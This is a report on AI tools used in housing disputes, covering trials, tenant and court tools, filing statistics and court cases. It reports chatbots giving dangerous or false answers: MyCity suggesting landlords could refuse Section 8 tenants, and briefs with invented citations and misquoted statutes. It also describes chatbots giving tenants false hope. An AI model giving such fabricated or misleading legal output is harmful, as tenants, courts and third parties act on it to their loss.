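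The trial will measure whether the offer reduces the number of households to which the council owes a legal duty to prevent or relieve homelessness. This is much closer to what matters than trust or test scores, but the number could rise even if more people end up housed, because the chatbot might help more of them ask the council for help.

Low use could also make a benefit hard to detect, as it may have done in Arizona. Suppose that, without the chatbot, the council would owe a duty to 10 percent of households. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size could reliably detect a fall to about 8.2 percent. If only a fifth of the households offered the chatbot used it, and they were at no greater risk than the rest, the chatbot would have to prevent almost nine in ten of the cases among them to produce that fall.

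The Southwark trial also reaches people before a crisis, so even a clear success would not show that a chatbot helps a tenant who already has a summons. Bernal and Caspi's Los Angeles trial will follow such tenants through court, but it tests notices, links and text messages. Stanford University researchers plan to evaluate AI tools in the same court, but those tools refer tenants to help, support settlement or check default judgments. The effect of AI advice on a tenant's own case would therefore remain untested.

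## AI tools built for tenants, legal aid offices and courts

Legal aid groups, universities and courts have built tools for eviction cases without waiting for trials of whether the tools work. The best-documented tools for tenants fill in court forms using fixed rules rather than a language model. Developers have mostly limited language models to lower-risk topics or to staff who can check the output. Almost all the published data are counts of users or documents, which show how many people a tool reaches but not whether it changes how cases end.

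### Court forms built from fixed questions

California's Tenant Power Toolkit, which tenant groups and eviction lawyers launched in July 2022, turns a tenant's replies to questions into an answer to an eviction lawsuit. *The Tenant Power Toolkit in 2023* (Ferrer and Appel, 2024) explains that the team coded the rules of California's 580 local jurisdictions, which creates tens of thousands of possible routes through the questions. The defences it can raise range from habitability to errors in the landlord's paperwork. The program can't invent a defence, but it can still be wrong if the tenant misreads a question or the team hasn't updated it for a change in local law.

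The Toolkit is free, while some alternatives are expensive. LAist describes a tenant near Sacramento who paid a lawyer $1,000 to help with his answer, and Ferrer and Appel report that small businesses charge Spanish-speaking tenants hundreds of dollars for poor paperwork. A tenant who later finds a lawyer can file an improved answer.

After a tool produces a form, the court still has to accept it. According to Tenant Power Toolkit's *Privacy Statement*, the team files the papers for Los Angeles County tenants who qualify for a fee waiver, and volunteers take over the file if the court rejects the papers. A tenant who gets a draft answer from a general chatbot doesn't have volunteers to take over if the court rejects it.

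In Massachusetts, Suffolk University's Legal Innovation and Technology Lab built a similar tool for tenants who face removal within 48 hours and want an appeal court to stop it. According to GovTech, a news site about government technology, clerks used to hand these tenants a yellow legal pad and tell them roughly what to write. A clinic that could help was open two hours a week. The tool asks for the same information at a fourth- to sixth-grade reading level and sends the finished request to the court. The university hosts the tool because courts have to stay neutral, and a court that chose what to tell one side could appear to be giving advice.

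These tools also depend on court procedures that their makers don't control. Shelterforce's *Tech Tools Help Tenants Push Back Against Problematic Landlords* (2025) describes an online form that the nonprofit JustFix built in 2020 so that New York tenants could ask the Housing Court to order repairs. In mid-2021 the court brought back a filing fee and a requirement to have each form notarized, and the tool stopped working.

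### Chatbots that answer housing questions

Roxanne, a chatbot for New York City tenants who need repairs, went online in January 2025. Sateesh Nori, a housing lawyer who teaches at New York University, developed it with the nonprofit Housing Court Answers and the software company Josef Legal. In an interview with Poggio (2025), *NYU Law Professor On His AI-Powered Tenants' Rights Bot*, Nori said the team had considered covering eviction but decided against it because a mistake could make someone lose their home. Tenants also had fewer places to get help with repairs, which the city's right to counsel doesn't cover.

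The team spent 13 months collecting statutes, articles and guides about repairs. When a tenant types "no heat", Roxanne finds the relevant passages and a language model turns them into a short list of steps. If the question is about anything else, Roxanne is supposed to reply that it has no answer. This should prevent many wrong answers on topics its sources don't cover, but not mistakes about repairs. Nori said a housing court judge had tried 100 ways to get a bad answer and never got one. Even if all 100 replies were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent. A judge also probably asks clearer questions than most tenants.

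A tenant who asks a repair chatbot about a heating problem may have stopped paying rent because of it, and may already have an eviction summons. Even a chatbot that doesn't cover eviction therefore needs to ask about court papers and tell anyone who has them to check their deadline.

New York City released the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to explain a wide range of city rules to business owners, but some of its answers were dangerous. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts tests from 2024 in which the chatbot suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, federal subsidies that pay part of the rent. A landlord who acted on this error could have harmed tenants who never used the chatbot.

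The city then improved some answers, restricted the questions the chatbot would take, and warned users not to treat its replies as legal advice. That warning doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by February 4. Building its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

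Roxanne's narrow scope probably made it safer than MyCity. But neither chatbot has a published error rate on a fair sample of questions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Tools for legal aid staff

The Legal Aid Society in New York uses a chatbot to support the 15 paralegals on its Housing Justice Helpline. Columbia law students helped develop it, according to the university's *AICoP* (2025). A paralegal asks a question, and GPT-4 answers using only documents that Legal Aid has checked. The chatbot can also translate the answer into Spanish or turn it into an email to the tenant. Certain terms, such as "domestic violence", trigger a review by a supervisor.

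Supervising lawyers also review the chatbot's replies weekly, monthly and quarterly. These reviews can find recurring faults, but a tenant with a deadline in a few days may act on a wrong answer before the next review. The paralegal therefore has to be the first to catch mistakes, during the call.

Other tools sort requests for legal help. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes five prototypes that Stanford students built with legal aid organizations. None was ready for the public by the summer of 2026. One prototype answers calls to a housing phone line that is open only part of the week. Many callers to the line hang up before they reach anyone. The prototype asks more than 100 questions in English or Spanish, checks whether the caller qualifies, and enters the answers in the organization's records.

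An early version could tell callers that they didn't qualify. The students removed that feature, partly because test callers began to give false information when they sensed they would be rejected. The tool now gives a provisional assessment, and a person decides whether the caller qualifies. When the organization's own paralegals tried the system, it rejected someone too early, sent a case to the wrong place and failed in Spanish. None of these three faults had appeared in tests with invented callers and other students.

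Another prototype helps volunteers look for legal defects in an eviction notice. The first version searched for fixed patterns in the text and was never much more than 20 percent accurate. The students had more success with a language model that follows a written rule for each defect and must quote the words in the notice that support its finding. But two experienced reviewers who checked the same notices disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the model, so some of the model's apparent errors may be on questions where housing lawyers disagree.

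### Combining fixed questions with a language model

A third Stanford prototype combines the two methods to help tenants ask a judge to set aside a default judgment. A Los Angeles tenant who never received the summons may first learn of the case from the sheriff's notice on the door. The tenant then has only days to explain what happened in a declaration, a written statement made under penalty of perjury.

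The tool starts with fixed questions about the tenant and the case and collects any relevant documents. A language model then talks with the tenant about why they didn't answer and turns a confused account into a clear statement. The legal argument and citations come from templates that lawyers have approved. The tool combines the statement, the argument and the court forms into one packet.

| Part of the tool | Error it helps prevent | Error that can remain |
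|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Nobody asks for a required fact | The tenant gives the wrong date |
| Language model that ties each sentence to the tenant's words or documents | A muddled story, or an invented fact | The statement omits something important |
| Templates approved by lawyers | A fabricated citation | The template is out of date or doesn't fit the case |
| Automatic assembly | A missing form or mismatched details | The tenant files late or doesn't send the landlord a copy |
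| Trained helper who checks the packet | A mistake the tenant can't recognize | The helper misses it too |

AI tools can also lose details during a long conversation. In a related prototype that writes letters to landlords for disabled tenants, the model could leave out a request the tenant had made early on, such as permission for a support animal. The finished letter still read well, so the omission was not obvious. The students fixed this by saving each important fact as the tenant gave it and writing the letter from that record.

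A small experiment supports using a language model for the tenant's account of the facts and templates for the legal wording. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) tested GPT-4o on five flawed letters from tenants reporting a problem in their apartment. GPT-4o's questions covered all the missing information, and all five corrected letters met the requirements. For an employment contract that had to follow set wording, only one of five corrected versions complied. Five examples of each are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the researchers wrote the replies to the model's questions themselves.

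They also counted a fact as invented only if it was entirely new. If a tenant reported losing a laptop, the model could add that this had caused financial loss without it counting as invented. Such an addition might be acceptable in a letter to a landlord, but in a sworn declaration the tenant would be responsible for it.

The Stanford students first planned to give their tool directly to tenants. They redesigned it for staff after tests showed that stressed users tended to trust polished documents without checking them. Hagan and Al Haider accept that a lack of other help can justify building a tool, but not releasing it without supervision when its failures are predictable. But with this approach, the tool will reach only as many tenants as trained helpers can serve.

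The students who built the notice checker suggested that a tool with 70 percent accuracy and mandatory lawyer review might be safer than one with 95 percent accuracy and no review. That would be true only if the reviewer caught most of the extra mistakes. The Los Angeles caseworkers described earlier often accepted wrong suggestions, although they had no quotations to check. Requiring the model to quote its evidence should make review easier, but quotations won't help a reviewer notice a defence that the model missed.

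### Licensing rules and providers' terms

The rules against unlicensed legal advice also push developers towards tools for staff. A tool can safely list the defences available in Los Angeles, but it is less clear whether it can lawfully tell a particular tenant to raise a habitability defence and reject the landlord's offer.

Lauritsen and Westermann warn that form-filling tools with a lot of guidance already come close to giving legal advice. A chatbot that helps a tenant write a factual statement could draw accusations of practising law without a licence and coaching a witness. They suggest making sure users understand that they have no lawyer, and telling the court and the other side that AI helped with the documents.

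In September 2025, a federal appeals court made these rules harder to challenge in New York. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train nonlawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts, and a judge had barred the state from prosecuting them. In *Upsolve v. James*, the appeals court cancelled the judge's order and told him to reconsider the case under a test more favourable to the state. The case concerned human advisers, so the court didn't decide what software may do.

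AI companies also limit the use of their models for legal help. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to provide tailored legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review legal guidance that an organization offers to consumers through its models. A legal aid office can meet such terms by having its lawyers check the output, but a volunteer group without a lawyer may struggle to. General chatbots still answer legal questions despite these terms. In the March 2026 test described earlier, ChatGPT told a tenant in New South Wales what to do about a notice.

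A careful developer may limit a tenant tool to general information, while a general-purpose chatbot with no housing lawyer involved recommends a course of action. The limits protect tenants from bad advice that they can't recognize, but they also make it hard to build a specialist tool for some of the most important decisions, such as whether to sign a repayment plan in the courthouse hallway.

### The Los Angeles court's tools

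Courts can avoid some of these problems by using AI to check the landlord's papers rather than to advise the tenant. The Los Angeles court's Default Assistant is designed for this kind of check, but the version Stanford researchers have tested covers only debt collection. It checks requests for default judgment from debt buyers, which are companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them.

The court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year, and its staff lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. Trained law students spent about 14 minutes on each case and found that 4 percent should not have ended in default judgment at all. That is only about eight cases, so the true share is uncertain. In 10 percent the judgment should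 have been smaller, and 32 percent contained errors that the company suing should have corrected before judgment.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), explains how the tool works. It turns the scanned files, about 55 pages per case, into text and finds the pages relevant to each legal requirement. A language model picks out passages as evidence, and a program discards any that it can't find in the original file. The model then judges from the remaining passages whether the company has met the requirement. A staff member sees the recommendation with the passages highlighted and makes the decision. The check against the original file keeps invented passages out of the evidence, but the tool can still overlook a page or misread a genuine passage.

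An eviction version would need different rules. It could check whether a landlord had requested a default before the tenant's deadline to respond, which in California depends on how the server delivered the papers. But it could check only what the landlord had filed, so the papers would look complete even if the server had falsely sworn to handing the tenant the summons. Many of the errors it did find might only delay the case, because the landlord could correct the request and refile it.

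The court's second AI project, Referral Routing, would ask people about their situation and list suitable sources of legal help. Stanford Law School describes plans for a chatbot on the court's website that people could also reach through court forms, public kiosks and staff. The tool would avoid much of the problem of giving legal advice by sending tenants to someone who can give it. It would save tenants time searching, but it can't add appointments at legal aid offices that are already full.

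The third project is an online platform where landlords and tenants could settle. Stanford University says it plans to design the platform with the American Arbitration Association and the company ODR.com. The court's existing platform settled five eviction cases in two years, so the first difficulty will be getting people to use the new one. More settlements would not necessarily help tenants. In Boston, most orders to leave followed an agreement the tenant had signed. An evaluation would need to measure whether tenants stayed in their homes and could afford the payments.

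It is less clear what stage these projects have reached. *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, a page from Stanford Impact Labs, which funds the work, describes the Default Assistant and Referral Routing as being in pilots and the settlement platform as still to be designed, but Stanford Law School describes Referral Routing as still in development. The published results for the Default Assistant come from a simulation with law students, not from court staff deciding live cases.

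### Counts of use and evidence of results

The tools already in use have produced more data, but of limited kinds.

| Tool | Use or savings reported | Evidence about results |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant Power Toolkit | 6,757 households by the end of 2023, and about 500 answers a month in Los Angeles County in 2025 | Its main programmer says defaults fell, but gives no figures |
| Suffolk court forms | About 20 data-entry steps saved per filing | One account of a halted eviction |
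| Roxanne | At least 1,000 uses in its first three to four weeks | Positive comments from users |
| Legal Aid Society chatbot | Faster calls, with no figures | None on tenants' cases |

LawHelp Interactive, a national service that hosts form-filling tools for many kinds of legal problems, has the largest document count. Lauritsen and Westermann report that it has produced more than a million sets of documents a year. This shows large demand for free forms, but a completed document may never reach a court, and the court may reject it if it does.

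The halted eviction in Massachusetts is better evidence that a form can matter. GovTech reports that a constable began removing a tenant's belongings at 9:30 a.m. The tenant filed a request from her phone at about 9:45, and by 10 a judge had halted the eviction because of a problem with how the lower court had handled it. She could hardly have reached the clerk's office in Boston in that time. But the story doesn't show how often judges grant such requests, or whether she kept her home.

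The Toolkit reaches many tenants for a largely volunteer project. Shelterforce reports that the Toolkit produced 500 answers a month, equal to about 10 percent of eviction cases in the county. If about 40 percent of tenants there file an answer, according to the plan for the Los Angeles notice trial, the Toolkit produced roughly a quarter of all answers. The Arizona self-help website, by contrast, went largely unused.

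How tenants find the Toolkit may explain much of that difference. Nearly a third of its early users came from Stay Housed LA, a legal aid program that refers everyone who asks it for help. Tenants' groups and legal aid offices also help people answer the questions, and the team runs weekly workshops at a law library near the courthouse. An AI tool that converses better but has no such partners might reach fewer people.

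The same referrals make it hard to tell how many defaults the Toolkit prevents. A tenant who has already contacted a legal aid program is more likely than most to file an answer anyway, perhaps with a paper form. Some legal aid offices also use the Toolkit routinely, so it may replace an answer a lawyer would otherwise have written. In those cases it saves staff time without changing whether the tenant defaults.

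Countywide figures don't settle the question either. The share of Los Angeles tenants who answered fell between 2019 and 2023, although the Toolkit was available for the last year and a half. It might have fallen further without the tool. The notice trial now running in the court should give a better estimate because it randomly selects which tenants get a link to a free online tool for filing an answer.

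## Court records and reported cases of AI use in housing disputes

Many tenants who use AI probably turn to a general chatbot rather than a specialist tool, and nobody counts them. Court records could still show whether more people are going to court without a lawyer. In federal courts, the number of people suing without a lawyer has nearly doubled since chatbots spread, but their chances of winning seem to have changed little. No study has measured this in eviction courts. News reports and published decisions describe housing cases that people won or lost after using AI, but in several of them something other than AI probably decided the result.

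### People without lawyers in federal courts

For about twenty years, at least one side had no lawyer in roughly 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so there is no sign that people dropped their lawyers in large numbers.

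Almost all the growth came from people who brought a case, not from people who had to defend one.

| Who had no lawyer | Cases a year, 2015–2022 average | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The person suing | 19,705 | 39,167 |
| The person being sued | 4,650 | 3,896 |
| Both | 775 | 1,081 |

A tenant in an eviction case is a defendant, and so belongs to the group that shrank slightly. That decline doesn't mean chatbots are useless to defendants. People can choose whether to sue but not whether they are sued, so easier drafting can't directly create more defendants. It could lead more defendants to respond, but these counts don't measure responses.

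Shah and Levy also grouped case types by how often people had handled them alone before 2022. The share without lawyers rose sharply in types where this was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely changed in types such as patents and product liability. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked only at plaintiffs and found a similar overall rise, from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent after it. In real property cases, the share rose by 7.2 percentage points.

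Other reports about housing cases in federal court are less systematic. TechRound's *AI Gave Everyone a Lawyer* reports that self-represented filings under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, rose 69 percent in the first nine months of 2025. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, describe a wave of self-represented lawsuits with fabricated citations and debunked arguments. These lawyers work for the companies being sued, so they may be more likely to mention bad lawsuits than good ones.

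### Whether chatbots caused the increase

Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by 3 points a year afterwards. There was no clear jump at the release, but none would be expected if people took up chatbots gradually. The timing is consistent with chatbots contributing to the increase, but everyone gained access to them at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group.

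*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares self-representation in ordinary cases with a comparison group, prisoners' petitions, across 89 federal districts. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in ordinary cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after the researchers adjusted for an earlier upward trend. If the courts had become easier for everyone to use without a lawyer, it should have risen by about the same amount in both. The researchers work for an AI company, micro1, but this result comes from court data, not the company's own tests.

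Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy overlooked other causes. Household debt was rising, and in 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that had enforced consumer and civil rights laws, which left people to sue for themselves. The comparison with prisoners can't rule out either cause, because both would mainly affect people outside prison.

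Debt is the less convincing of the two explanations. According to Georgetown Law's response itself, people who fall behind on debts get sued, which would produce more defendants without lawyers, but the growth was among plaintiffs. Weaker enforcement fits better, and the largest increase came in 2025. But the share had already risen by about 3 points in fiscal year 2024, before the enforcement cuts. Chatbots therefore probably caused much of the increase, although nobody has separated their effect from that of the other causes.

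Court papers also contain direct evidence of AI writing. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's response argues that AI detectors are unreliable and that nobody had tested this one on legal text. But the detector flagged only one of about 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't account for most of the rise. It may still have missed complaints that people drafted with AI and then rewrote.

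### Success rates

Cohen-Sasson also compared how cases ended in civil rights and in a broad category of cases brought under other statutes. Nobody had recorded which plaintiffs used AI, so he scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain favoured words, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint with a high combined score counted as AI-flagged. The main comparison covers complaints written freely instead of on a court form.

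| Finished cases filed since ChatGPT's release | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a judgment for either side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words versus 4.4 in the others, but courts dismissed them more often. The difference in wins is too uncertain to interpret because the 6.4 percent win rate is based on only three wins in 47 judgments.

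These figures don't show that using AI makes a person more likely to lose. A chatbot may encourage people to file claims they would otherwise have dropped, and those claims are probably weaker on average. The same person with the same claim might do better with AI than without it. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also had high scores, so the flagged group includes some that people wrote themselves. Many recent cases were also still open, and cases that last longer may end differently.

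Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases ended overall. In its response, Georgetown Law interprets the same data more favourably, noting that people without lawyers lost 6 percent less than before and settled 3 percent more. Cohen-Sasson points out that if more people file and the same proportion win, more people win in total.

Low-income people seem to have gained less of this access than others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Filings with a waiver grew by about 30 percent and filings without one by about 70 percent, according to a rough calculation from Cohen-Sasson's counts. Most tenants facing eviction have low incomes, so the growth in federal court filings may overstate how much chatbots have helped them.

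### State courts and the missing eviction data

None of these three studies covers eviction courts, because landlords file eviction cases in state courts. In November 2026, Stanford researchers published the first attempt to measure AI writing in state trial courts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the share of complaints in Santa Clara County, California, with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco. Both counties' figures exclude debt collection cases.

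The researchers built their own method because an AI detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on which of its existing settings was used. They collected filings that judges had found to contain fabricated citations, which almost certainly involved AI, and filings from before ChatGPT. They then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like the first collection than the second. Stanford HAI describes the estimates as conservative.

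The landlord writes the complaint in an eviction case, so applying this method only to complaints would measure AI use by landlords and reveal little about tenants, even if the method were perfect. To study tenants, researchers would have to examine tenants' answers and later requests, such as requests to set aside a default.

It is also unclear whether eviction courts will see a similar rise. Shah and Levy think the effect in state courts is probably larger, because the rules are simpler and the fees lower. But in Zhang and colleagues' economic model, AI helps by making documents cheaper to draft, so it matters less in proceedings that use short forms. A California tenant responds to an eviction case largely on a court form. A chatbot can help the tenant choose defences, but it doesn't remove the filing fee or the need to take a day off work.

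Since most tenants already have no lawyer, the share without one can't rise much. A better measure would be the share who file an answer in court, which courts could calculate from their own records. In Los Angeles, it would still be hard to credit chatbots with a rise in that share, because during the same years California doubled the time tenants have to answer.

### A rent reduction in London

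The clearest recent success is a dispute over a rent increase in south London, described in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026), which retells a story from the local publication *London Centric*. A renter whom reporters call David was paying about $3,400 a month for a one-bedroom flat when his landlord proposed an increase of £17.92 (about $24). David looked up similar flats on the property listings site Zoopla and asked an AI model to draft an argument that the new rent was out of line with the area. He also used AI to check his work and organize the evidence. The tribunal rejected the increase, found that he was already paying too much, and cut his rent by about $279 a month.

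It was a sensible use of AI, since few people would hire a lawyer over $24 a month. But other renters often get similar results. *The Evidence Gap*, by the property data company LonRes, found 108 rent tribunal decisions that stated both the landlord's proposed rent and the rent the tribunal set. The tribunal set a lower rent than the landlord proposed in 73 percent of them, with a median reduction of 7.5 percent. David's new rent was roughly 9 percent below his landlord's proposal, so his reduction was close to that of a typical successful challenge.

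His evidence may not have been decisive either. LonRes found that tribunals give little weight to asking prices, such as those on Zoopla, and prefer the rents actually agreed for similar homes. Shelter's *Rent increases for private tenants* explains that the tribunal considers local rents as well as each side's submissions, so it might have reached the same figure with a much weaker application.

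The law had also made a challenge much safer. Since May 1, 2026, the tribunal can't set a rent above the landlord's proposal, according to Shelter's *Challenging a rent increase*. A landlord also can't evict a tenant for applying, so David risked little more than the £47 fee and his time. In LonRes's sample, which includes decisions under the old rules, 9 percent of tenants got a higher rent than the landlord had asked for.

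AI may have mattered most before the tribunal saw the case, by making the application easy enough to be worth the trouble. That would be a real benefit, but measuring it would require knowing how many renters apply only because they have a chatbot, which one renter's case can't show.

### An eviction appeal in Tennessee

Samuel Robinson's case went much worse when he appealed his eviction without a lawyer. InternetUA's *Чоловік використав ШІ для оскарження виселення, але той вигадав судові цитати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on one by the television station WKRN, describes the case. The Tennessee Court of Appeals found that Robinson's brief had the hallmarks of AI writing. The court decisions he cited were real, but the brief often gave wrong dates, invented quotations or false reference numbers. It also misquoted the Tennessee statute on a landlord's duty to maintain the home.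 Judge Andy Bennett remarked that the quotation would have been very helpful to Robinson if it had been accurate. To catch the errors, Robinson would have had to open each decision and look for the quoted words.

Robinson also relied heavily on tenant protections in the Uniform Residential Landlord and Tenant Act, a model law written for states to adopt. InternetUA reports that Tennessee never adopted it. Tennessee has its own statute with almost the same name, and a chatbot that answers from general knowledge of American housing law could easily confuse the two. A tenant would have little reason to suspect the mistake.

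Robinson would probably have lost his home even without the fabricated quotations in his brief. He had not given the appeal court a transcript or a written statement of the evidence from his trial, so it had little basis for questioning the trial court's findings. Zachary Oswald of the Legal Aid Society of Middle Tennessee said that Robinson had no legal defence once he fell behind on rent.

AI may still have affected Robinson in other ways. Oswald warned that a chatbot can give tenants with losing cases false hope, so they rely on its assurances instead of preparing to move. An appeal takes time that Robinson might have spent negotiating a move-out date or looking for another home. But he might have appealed without a chatbot, and an appeal can sometimes delay a removal. The reporting doesn't settle either point.

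Better AI help would have meant advising Robinson that he needed a record of the trial, that Tennessee law gave him little to argue, and that legal aid might help him plan his next step, rather than writing him a more persuasive brief. A chatbot that only writes the appeal it was asked for gives none of this advice.

### How courts treat fabricated citations

Courts increasingly hold people without lawyers responsible for what AI writes for them. The fullest explanation comes from an Arizona dispute over a will. Jeffrey Kotchka appealed without a lawyer, and six of the eight legal citations in his brief were faulty, including two to cases that didn't exist. The court ordered him to explain himself in writing and then to testify under oath, and he admitted that he had not checked any of the citations.

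*Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* (Furuya, 2026), issued in July 2026, was the first published Arizona decision on the use of AI in court documents. The court did not object to AI use in itself, and listed editing for clarity, checking grammar and summarizing long documents as ways it could help people who can't afford a lawyer. But it required whoever signs a document to check that its citations are real and accurate. The court acknowledged that people without lawyers may not know that AI invents cases and often lack easy access to legal databases, but held that neither problem excuses them from checking.

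The court struck out Kotchka's false citations, which left his arguments with no legal support, and upheld the decision against him. It also ordered him to pay his sister's court costs and the part of her lawyers' fees that the false citations had caused. The court did not accept his lack of intent to deceive as an excuse, but did consider it in choosing the penalty.

He had several chances to correct the brief and took none, which counted against him. His sister's lawyers had pointed out the errors in their reply. A tenant who discovers a fabricated citation after filing would therefore do well to withdraw it at once. The Arizona statute behind the fee award also covers anyone who "defends a claim" without substantial justification, so it could apply to a tenant who is being sued.

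In March 2026, a California appeal court warned in *Sheerer v. Panas* that its rules against fabricated citations apply to people without lawyers, but it imposed no penalty, according to *Sanctions*, a post on a blog about attorneys' fees. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that by August another California appeal court had ordered a self-represented married couple to pay the other side's lawyers' fees for the appeal because they had relied on nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotations. The court left the trial court to set the amount.

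Lawyers can face much larger penalties. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes an Oregon lawyer who was ordered to pay $109,700, possibly a record for a federal court. But even a small fee award could seriously hurt a tenant who already owes rent, and could add to their debt to the landlord.

All of the self-represented people in these decisions had filed appeals, which depend on written legal argument. Most tenants never appeal. A tenant who answers on a court form usually needs to state facts and check the right boxes, not cite case law, and can avoid most of this risk by leaving out any unverified citation. The risk is greater for a tenant who uses a chatbot to write a demurrer, a motion or an appeal.

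### Whether the landlord can demand the chats

A tenant's confidential conversations with a lawyer are normally protected from the other side, but it is less clear whether conversations with a chatbot are. Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results. In United States v. Heppner, a New York judge ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not protected, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant had not used it at his lawyer's direction. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan judge refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over records of AI use, treating them as part of the plaintiff's own preparation for the case.

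A tenant without a lawyer is more like the Michigan plaintiff, but neither ruling binds a state eviction court, and many eviction cases end before either side demands documents. The uncertainty matters most when a tenant admits something damaging. For example, a tenant who tells a chatbot "I stopped paying before I noticed the leak" has created a written record that could badly damage a habitability defence, while telling a legal aid lawyer the same thing would carry much less risk.

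### Errors on the landlord's side

Landlords' lawyers also use AI and make the same mistakes. In Queens, New York, a landlord sued a tenant for possession of her home and $44,793 in unpaid rent. The tenant's Legal Aid lawyer asked the court to dismiss the case, and the landlord's lawyer cited seven fictitious cases in a written reply. *Idehen v Stoute-Phillip* (Judge Thermos, 2025) describes what happened when the court ordered the landlord's lawyer to explain.

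On the morning of the hearing, the lawyer filed 94 pages. He said he had used an AI tool without knowing that it could invent cases, and also blamed illness and malware on his office computer. He offered ten replacement cases, all real but mostly irrelevant. One was about a former football player's dispute with a company he had hired for legal services, and another was about an injured sanitation worker. Some of the summaries carried a notice that AI had helped to write them, so the lawyer had apparently used AI again to try to fix the earlier errors.

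The court dismissed the landlord's lawsuit because the written demand for rent required before suing was defective, not because of the fictitious cases. The tenant's lawyer had raised the defect. A tenant without a lawyer might not have noticed it, and would have struggled to discover that the cases the landlord cited were invented.

Before the Queens case, LAist reported in 2023 that a Los Angeles law firm specializing in evictions had cited false cases in court, and asked whether the firm had misused AI. Such errors may be especially hard to catch in eviction courts, where the landlord's lawyer usually faces a tenant with no legal training. If the tenant doesn't come to court, only the judge or the court's staff can notice a false citation. A chatbot could help a tenant look up each case the landlord cites, but the tenant would still need to open the decision itself, because the chatbot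 could wrongly confirm that a case is real.

AI can also cause problems before anyone files in court. In North Carolina, a tenant faced eviction after a landlord's chatbot approved a later payment. A tenant who gets such a message should save it, because it may be the only proof of the agreement. A court would decide whether the message binds the landlord, so a cautious tenant would also ask a person at the landlord's office to confirm it in writing.

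### What the database of fabricated citations counts

News reports about AI in court often cite a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. OPB reported in April 2026 that it contained more than 1,200 cases, about 800 of them from American courts. Furuya's decision put the total at 1,751 by July 13, with 1,208 from American courts. The database grew by roughly five cases a day between those counts, although some of the additions may be older decisions.

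OPB describes the database as a count of courts penalizing people for AI errors. Stanford HAI describes it more broadly, as including cases in which a judge accuses a party of using fictitious citations or criticizes them for it, whether or not a penalty follows. The database covers both lawyers and people without lawyers, in every kind of case.

A fabricated citation appears in the database only if someone files it, the other side or the judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and the decision becomes public. In eviction cases the later steps often don't happen, because few cases reach trial and judges have little reason to write about legal citations in the rest. A tenant could cite a fabricated case and then sign an agreement in the hallway, and the database would have no record of the error.

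The database also leaves out most of the errors that could lead a tenant to lose their home. It wouldn't include a tenant who missed the deadline to answer because a chatbot gave the wrong date, or one who rejected a good repayment plan because a chatbot overstated the strength of a defence. These tenants may never file anything that a judge could criticize.

Even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate without the number of documents that people wrote with AI. If Americans had filed 100,000 such documents, 1,208 cases would mean that about 1 in 80 led to a recorded problem, compared with about 1 in 8,000 if they had filed 10 million. The wide range of results from the Stanford detector shows how hard it is to find the true number. The growth of the database could reflect more AI use, more careful judges or more errors per document.

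The press, by contrast, is more likely to cover a renter who used a chatbot and beat a landlord than one who asked a chatbot for help and then lost by default. Many people who use AI and win may also never mention it. Even ten times as many reported wins would not show how often AI users win, or how many of those winners would have won without AI.

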